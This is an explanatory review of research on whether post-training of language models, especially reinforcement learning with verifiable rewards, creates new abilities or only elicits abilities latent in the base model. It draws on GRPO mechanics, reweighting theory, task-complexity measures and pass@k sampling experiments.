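# Whether gains from post-training of language models are durable capability or superficial effects

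## What post-training does, and four ways its gains can be superficial

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training is all the training after that, which uses example answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Scores on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following then rise, often steeply, but researchers disagree about what the higher scores reflect. The model may have gained a new skill, or easier access to one it already had. Some of the gains may also hold only under the conditions of the test, such as very long reasoning or many tries at each problem.

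### What each kind of training does

Pretraining produces a base model that has absorbed facts, worked solutions, program code and the style of textbooks and forums, but only continues a text in a plausible way. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since web pages contain both. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contained no worked examples.

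Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but the training text consists of prompts followed by good answers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. People write the examples, collect them from forums, or generate them with another model.

Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better. In the method OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared answers.

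Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The program compares a final answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and the model earns a reward only if the check succeeds. Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, coined the name while documenting the full training of an open family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each stage of their recipe starts from the model that the previous stage produced, and for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, they give scores after each one:

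| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred chat answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference training raised the chat score the most but lowered the MATH score by a few points. RLVR then raised the MATH score above its earlier level. Recall of facts hardly changed. The team's released RLVR problem sets come from the same families as some of the tests, including MATH and GSM8K, so the last column alone doesn't show whether the model improved at mathematics broadly or only at that kind of problem.

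Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, usually by SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek used R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, to train smaller models this way. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these distilled models outperformed their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts. They also outperformed the same small models trained with reinforcement learning instead, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). This is probably because a distilled model learns from answers it might never have written, whereas a model in RLVR learns only from its own. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the smaller model lacked.

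Developers now combine these methods freely. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes a recipe that spread during 2026, in which a lab trains several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distils them into a single student. To find out where the student's skill came from, one has to look at the specialist models too.

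### One step of RLVR

Much of the argument turns on what reinforcement learning can do with a problem that the model cannot yet solve, so the mechanics deserve a closer look. Most RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Take one competition problem and a group size G of 8. The model writes eight separate answers, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The checker marks each answer 1 or 0. The trainer works out the average mark μ and the standard deviation σ of the marks, and gives each answer an "advantage":

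A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is that answer's own mark. If two of the eight are right, μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer then shifts the model's weights a little, in the direction that makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. One number applies to every token of an answer. A right answer that rests on a lucky guess gets the same push as one with sound reasoning.

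Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the exact size of this update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. With k right answers in a group of G, σ is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest at an even split and zero when k is 0 or G.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, they therefore change nothing, because every mark equals the average. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch holds only problems with mixed results.

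Groups in which every answer gets the same mark, and which therefore give no update, are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same mark is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight gives no update about two times in three. At a solve rate of 0.1%, this happens more than 99 times in 100. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would give no update, including groups for problems that were too easy and for problems that were too hard.

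So RLVR cannot work on a problem directly until the model has solved it at least once unaided, which is the simplest reason to suspect that it only amplifies what the model can already do. But training on other problems can still help indirectly, because all problems share the same weights and an update from one changes the model's answers to others. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model through a few steps of training. On a separate test set, the model had failed all 64 attempts at each of 134 problems. Soon afterwards, in the better of two continuations, it solved an average of 12 of them at least once, although it had not trained on them. Part of this is chance, since about 5 other problems went from solved to unsolved. Among the training problems, 120 became solved and 116 became unsolved. This is weak evidence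 that training on some problems helps with others. Zhu and colleagues also changed the training rule so that all-wrong groups produce an update, by penalising some failures more heavily than others according to how much of the model's uncertainty falls early in the answer.

### From LIMA to the reasoning models

The word "superficial" entered the debate in 2023, before the term RLVR existed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only settles "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, 250 of them written by hand, without reinforcement learning.

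Human judges then compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as Google Bard's or better in 58%. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind brought no improvement.

These results are good evidence about chat but much weaker evidence about mathematics or programming, because the judges chose the answer they liked better, and format and tone heavily influence that choice. An early critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that the LIMA experiments included no standard benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues conceded that the model was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer.

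*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also supported the superficial alignment hypothesis, reporting strong results from prompting a base model without changing its weights. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) group the arguments from this period by whether they rely on few training examples, few changed parameters, or prompting alone, and restate the hypothesis formally in terms of the shortest program that reaches a given score. They also report the main objection, that scores on many tasks keep improving through far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis would suggest.

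Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, came next. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported similar scores for the two on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, with 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. A sister model, R1-Zero, mattered more to the debate. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, using simple rules to reward correct answers and a fixed layout. Its score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it began checking its own work and trying alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

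It is hard to call that a change of format, but it is less clear whether it is a new ability. Guo and colleagues describe it both ways. They set out to encourage "new reasoning capabilities", but they conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which the training unlocks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what chat training changes lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but suggests that reasoning gains may go deeper.

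Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 paper, made the best-known case for the other side in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a chassis and an engine, spends the year improving the aerodynamics, and often gains more from that than from the next year's change of chassis. One of his examples is the open model OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining.

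However, Lambert's essay calls LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, since training a base model on some mathematics problems can raise its scores across a range of reasoning tests. The gains are large and very important, but Lambert still thinks they come mostly from abilities latent in the pretrained model.

The essay also considers the rival view that post-training teaches specific skills. Its example is OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset researchers used to improve a model's mathematics by fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of that gain came early in the training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now goes well past it. This comparison somewhat understates how much data reinforcement learning uses, because the model answers each problem many times. In the short experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 1,024 problems with eight answers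 each over ten steps produced about 82,000 answers. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. But the essay's working rule, that it is often safer to assume the model met the skill in pretraining, makes the elicitation view difficult to refute, because hardly anyone outside the labs can search the pretraining data.

Soon afterwards, the dispute turned to an experiment by Yue and colleagues, who reported that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions if both get enough attempts at each problem.

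### Four questions about a gain

People in this dispute often argue about different things. Someone who calls a gain superficial may be talking about where it came from, how much it depends on help, how general it is or how long it lasts.

LIMA and Lambert are mainly concerned with the origin of gains. Elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do within a feasible budget of attempts and computing. Capability creation means making it able to do something it could not do before within that budget. The definitions need a budget because a program that typed tokens at random would produce any proof given an astronomical number of tries, so without a limit every gain would count as elicitation.

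Dependence means that a gain appears only under certain conditions. A score may need many attempts or a large token budget (the maximum length of reasoning and answer that the model may write). It may need a scaffold, which is software around the model that supplies tools, memory, search or repeated tries. It may also need privileged help that ordinary use would not provide, such as hints or a perfect checker. R1-Zero's 77.9% is an average over single answers, and the same model reached 86.7% when testers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. The model's answers also grew far longer during training, so a tight limit on length could lower even the 77.9% score.

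A gain is general if it transfers to tasks unlike those in training. R1-Zero did well on graduate-level science questions as well as on mathematics, but it wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, the chat test, while the finished R1 scored 87.6 after several further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning on broader material.

Persistence means that a gain survives when developers train the model on something else. In Tülu 3, preference training lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. This is one test on one model, and a few points may be noise, but a drop is worrying because it could mean that later training eroded an earlier gain.

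A gain can be superficial in one of these ways but not in others. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations of more than one turn, yet the model could hold one to some extent. Of its 42 turns, 45.2% were excellent and 15 failed. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model, 76.1% of turns were excellent and only 1 of 46 failed. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch, so they probably elicited an ability it already had. But the improvement carried over to new conversations, and a user would notice it at once.

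In one imaginary case, a base model can do a calculation step by step but usually writes only the answer, and a few hundred examples train it to write out the steps. The skill isn't new, but the habit of using it helps with algebra, accounting and programming, and may well last because most later training data will also contain worked answers. In another imaginary case, a company fine-tunes a model on a private programming language that appears in no public text. This skill is clearly new, but it is of little use for anything else, and later training on ordinary chat may erase it.

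Evidence about one question therefore seldom answers another. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and the trained model solves it nine times in ten. That is evidence about where the skill came from, but it doesn't show whether the trained model will do better on other problems, or still do as well after its next round of training. The base model's rare success also doesn't make the gain small, since few users will sample a thousand answers and sort them.

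The answers matter for several practical judgements. Forecasters need to know whether post-training only brings out skills the base model already has or also adds new ones. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. If the base model limits what post-training can achieve, that computing should bring smaller and smaller gains until someone pretrains a better base model. The answers also affect how to interpret tests for dangerous abilities. If such abilities are latent, testers may miss them by prompting the model badly, and someone with a little fine-tuning data may later bring them out. If training creates them, a test that finds nothing is valid only until the next training run. Post-training also produces a model's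 safe behaviour, sometimes with very little data. LIMA had only 13 safety examples among its 1,000 and still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though it did worse when the harmful purpose was implicit. Behaviour that takes so little training to instil may also take little to remove, and Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could undo the protections of a publicly released model such as R1.

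## Theory: what reweighting a model can and cannot do

RLVR trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so one can think of the training as reweighting, in which the trained model produces the same texts as the base model but in different proportions. For a single problem, with a penalty for differing from the base model, there is an exact formula for the optimal proportions.

### The best distribution under a penalty

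The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the answers the new model gives, work out how many times more probable each has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if the two models agree and grows as they part. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the new model's, R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the q that maximises

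E_q[R(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over the new model's answers. The solution is

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof, as in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), takes a few lines. Rearranging the solution gives R(y) = β · log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

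β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the only optimum. Physicists know q* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

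With a pass/fail reward, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let c be the base model's total probability of answering correctly. Every right answer gains a factor of exp(1/β) over every wrong one, so the new probability of answering correctly is

c · exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

At β = 0.1 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Halving β squares it, to about 485 million.

| Base model's chance of a right answer | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
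|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

The steep drop in the middle column comes from the penalty for moving probability. Shifting all of it onto right answers incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/c), where c is the starting model's probability of a right answer. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 when c is 1%, well below the reward of 1. When c is one in a million, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward, so the optimum mostly leaves the model as it was. The same training setup can therefore greatly improve one skill and barely change another, only because the model started with a lower probability of getting the second right.

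Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, derive two more consequences of ideal reweighting. First, since every right answer gains the same factor, the proportions among right answers stay fixed, so a rare elegant proof remains just as rare relative to the routine one. Second, the chance of success cannot fall on any problem, so pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, cannot fall either. Yet Wu and colleagues found real RLVR models that had lost more problems than they gained when they and their base models got hundreds or thousands of attempts. So actual training isn't ideal reweighting, probably because one set of weights has to serve all problems and each update rests on a small sample of answers.

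The ceiling in the table also depends on β, which developers choose. Many RLVR runs, including DAPO, have no KL penalty. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum puts all its probability on right answers, however rare they were at the start. The formula describes well what a strong penalty prevents, but it gives no reason to think that RLVR without a penalty must stay near its base model.

### When is an answer out of reach?

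A stronger claim, which does not require the penalty, is that the set of texts an RLVR-trained model can produce (its "support") lies entirely within the base model's. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, quote this as a theorem from *The Invisible Leash*. It implies that RLVR can never discover a correct solution if the base model gives that solution a probability of exactly zero.

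This is true, but it almost never applies, because a language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it may be tiny but is never zero. The current version of *The Invisible Leash* makes this point itself, and adds that training can raise a solution from negligible to observable probability while the support in the strict sense stays the same. Zeros do arise when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, as it often does, but this is a setting that anyone can change. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

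So a claim that a solution is "outside the base model's support" needs to specify a number of attempts, just as a claim about elicitation does, and even a large number of failures doesn't prove it. If a base model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700, by Wu and colleagues' calculation. For a chance of 1 in 2,700 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an optimal success rate of 89%. Reweighting alone could therefore take a model from no successes in 8,192 attempts to solving the problem most of the time.

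Training can't reward a rare correct answer until that answer has been found. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many answers training has to check in a simplified setting where only the last layer learns and each problem has exactly one correct response, N tokens long. If the base model produces that response with probability α, the number grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of k, the number can grow as k^N, which is infeasible for anything longer than a few words. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the final pass-or-fail result can do much better.

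If each token is checked as the model writes it, the compute needed grows only with N times k. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without step-by-step checking, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. With a checker that marks every step, it can retry only the step that failed, so it needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total.

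These are worst-case results, and real models do far better. In the same simplified setting, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that pass/fail training may add almost nothing to a well-pretrained base model's average accuracy without an exponential number of checks. Yet that kind of training produced R1-Zero's large gain on AIME. One likely reason is that the base model in the proof has already learned from correct solutions to the same task, so the easy gains have been made. A real base model has learned from all sorts of text and has many half-reliable skills that nobody has yet trained it to use.

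### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. It defines elicitation as making behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation as changing the set.

On this view, whether a method is called SFT or reinforcement learning matters little. Distillation can create capabilities although it usually works by SFT, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only amplify existing ones. Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. The model already produces some of them all the time, and training makes them more consistent; much formatting and instruction-following is probably like this. Others appear only after many samples, and a reward can make them common,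 causing a jump in scores that looks like a new ability. Others require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling goes off course before reaching them. The hardest to reach are behaviours that the model has no basis for producing.

If reinforcement learning outperforms SFT trained on human-written examples, the gain may come from the checker's selection of the model's own rare successes. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reinforcement learning with SFT trained on those same successes.

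They call accessible support a diagnostic concept and offer no single way to measure it. Measuring it is difficult in the cases they propose as routes to creation, which are search, tools and new information.

Search software can reach the 20-step solution quickly, without changing the model's weights, by keeping correct partial solutions and discarding the rest. Li and Liu count this as extending what the model can reach, but they also list search among the budgets that define accessible support. A tester who allows the base model the same search would call later training on the solution elicitation, because the solution was already accessible, while one who allows only plain sampling would call it creation. Neither is wrong, but readers can learn very little from the label unless the tester states which budget applied.

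Lin and Xu prove that a code interpreter extends what a model can do, using a task that requires the m-bit output of a random function. A model without the tool can only guess, with probability 2^−m of being right, while a model with the tool calls the function and copies the result. Their second argument, about length, is more practical, because real functions are rarely so opaque and a model could in principle work through most computations in writing. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but writing out every check would exceed any practical token budget.

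Both arguments are sound, but the proof assumes the same language model with and without the tool, so the new ability belongs to the combination of model and interpreter. To find out whether training created any new ability, one would have to give the base model the interpreter too.

New information, such as who won an election held after a model's training data ends, should be the clearest example of what reweighting cannot provide. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested something close to this with 100 news events from after the cutoff of Meta's Llama-3 8B. One direct question asked which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a harder version asked for the artist's father. The base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no news from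 after the cutoff, it answered 32 correctly.

Some of those answers must have been guesses, or inferences from what the model had already learned. For short answers, accessible support can't distinguish knowledge from luck. If a model names a hundred pop stars, the right one will probably be among them, and a sampling test would then count the fact as accessible even though the model never learned it. When Raghavendra and colleagues then supplied the news itself, the fine-tuned model learned and used it better than the base model did. A test of old problems would miss this different kind of gain, which is in how well a model takes in new information.

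### How much information does post-training add?

Another approach avoids asking what the base model could have produced and measures how much one has to add to it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this with their shortest-program measure. For a task T and a score δ, they define its complexity C, in bits, without and with a model to draw on:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

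C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also read a model's weights θ for free

The information a model contains about a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that reaches it with the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks people care about, the first length is large and the second small. Both lengths depend on δ, since a program that gets 70% of problems right may be far shorter than one that gets 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the whole trade-off between length and score, and don't set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial.

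Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. But any program that works sets an upper limit on the second number. The team built such programs in three ways:

- The data method stores some training examples in the program, which fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it finds predictable takes up few bits.
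- The adapter method stores a small set of extra weights, already trained, which the program attaches to the model.
- The prompt method stores compressed instructions or worked examples and puts them in front of each question.

Prompts gave the best results among very short programs, data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Program length counts the Python script but not standard software libraries.

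Some of the programs are very short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Half a kilobyte seems too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the low starting scores must mostly reflect a failure to use abilities the model already had.

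The last few points required much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off on GSM8K only at about 6 gigabytes, the size of the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved scores, and the researchers estimated that high scores needed less than a kilobyte. They read this as a way to quantify what it means for post-training to surface earlier learning.

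There are two reasons for caution. First, the developers of both models had trained them for these tests by including GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training. Second, the comparison doesn't count the information in the post-trained weights, so it leaves out whatever post-training added to them. SmolLM3's scores suggest that it did add something. No program the team tried got the pretrained version above 58.4% on GSM8K, even by retraining every weight, whereas the post-trained version reached 82.8%. A better program may exist, but on this evidence the pretrained version needed more than the right prompt to reach the higher score.

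### Are a few bits superficial?

The critics' point that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning rests largely on experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples per task in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

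They also repeated LIMA's training recipe. Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This supports the doubt about using preferences, as LIMA did, to judge anything beyond chat.

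It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates reasoning ability. A model may need thousands of examples to do reliably what it can already do occasionally, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, but each correlation is based on only four levels of training, and in mathematics the two are close (r² of 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors).

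Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the two sides have different scores in mind. A short program can produce most of the improvement, but the rest may take far more information. This seems right, and it resolves much of the apparent conflict. But it leaves open whether a short program means a shallow change. The definition doesn't limit how long a program may run, so a few kilobytes of code could start weeks of training and still count as short.

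The problem is severe in RLVR because a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it succeeds one time in a million, almost nothing. An example solution carries far more. A 300-token solution carries 300 bits if the model would have given each token a probability of one half.

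A record of every reward in a training run, together with the base model, the problems, the training code and the random seed, is enough to replay the run and arrive at the same final weights. The rewards for the roughly 82,000 answers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues take up at most 10 kilobytes. Rewards for ten million answers would take up 1.25 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Measured by the size of the reward record, almost any gain from RLVR is small, whether training strengthened an existing behavior or built a skill from nothing.

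The game of Go shows that training on single-bit rewards can build new skill. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength by playing against itself, and each game gave it only one bit, a win or a loss. The rules of Go and the training code are short, and most of the skill came from computation. A language model in RLVR starts with far more knowledge and usually gets much less practice at any one thing, so elicitation is the better first guess for a short run, although the number of bits can't confirm it.

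## Repeated sampling: can the base model find the same answers with more attempts?

The most direct test for a latent skill is to let the base model try each problem many times and compare its results with the trained model's. Yue and colleagues did this for a wide range of models in 2025, and much of the later argument about RLVR responds to their results.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test. Nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

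1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gets 2 answers out of 10 right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both right answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the counting formula is unbiased. But when n equals k, as at the right-hand end of many published curves, it gives either 0 or 1 for each problem, so a single lucky answer decides whether the problem counts.

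A trained model might solve half the problems in a test in 90% of attempts and never solve the rest, while its base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts.

| Attempts (k) | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 10% |
| 14 | 50% | 51% |
| 64 | 50% | 96% |

In this example, the trained model is nine times as likely as the base model to be right on a single try, but it never solves more than 50% of the problems, and the base model overtakes it at the fourteenth attempt. Training made the model much more reliable on half the problems and unable to solve the rest.

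### The experiment by Yue and colleagues

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that the open project SimpleRL-Zoo had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They added two models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They also tested programming and image-based mathematics, but the starting models for those tests were already post-trained, so the comparison covers only the last stage of training.

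They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favour its more likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens. Answers in mathematics could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The prompts contained no worked examples. They sampled 128 answers per problem for most tests and 1,024 for the small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The trained models led with one attempt per problem, but the base models passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024, but their base models still overtook them. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

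To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved, defined as those it got right in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 of the hardest remaining problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

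They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the perplexity of each solution under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the solutions the base model is most likely to write.

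A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains three tokens to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand. They raise the perplexity by only about 2%, but the base model would choose all three about once in a billion attempts. Experiments that replace a few tokens in the base model's answers test more directly whether a few tokens are decisive.

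Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH. The choice made little difference. On held-out problems from the same set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a different test, all six finished slightly above the base model at k = 256. So the loss of coverage was small or absent at this stage, and it grew as training with GRPO went on:

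| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved coverage. A small KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its base, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't eliminate the coverage gap between them, so lost variety explains only part of that gap.

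Distillation gave a different result. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. This shows that a pass@k comparison can detect wider coverage when training adds solutions from another model.

### How firm are the crossings?

Many published crossings rest on gaps of one or two points at large k, which could be chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) used 1,000 problems to retest the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the original experiment. All four base models overtook their trained versions, at between 25 and 74 attempts. But only one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version, passed a test that required the trained model to be clearly ahead at first and clearly behind later, and that pair no longer passed after a correction for the number of tests. The crossings may still be real, because 1,000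 problems are often too few to confirm a gap of about a point.

The token limit also affects whether a crossing appears. Another trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, showed no crossing when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but a statistically clear one when the limit was 32,000. This is because the shorter limit cut off far more of the starting model's answers than of the trained model's.

On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, Yang found clear crossings for two models with 1.5 billion parameters and none for two with 7 billion. All four had started from distilled models. One of the smaller ones, ProRL-1.5B, led its starting model by 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128. The deficit came from 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once and ProRL-1.5B never solved. ProRL-1.5B nearly always finished its answers to these problems, and more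 than half of those answers gave the same wrong result.

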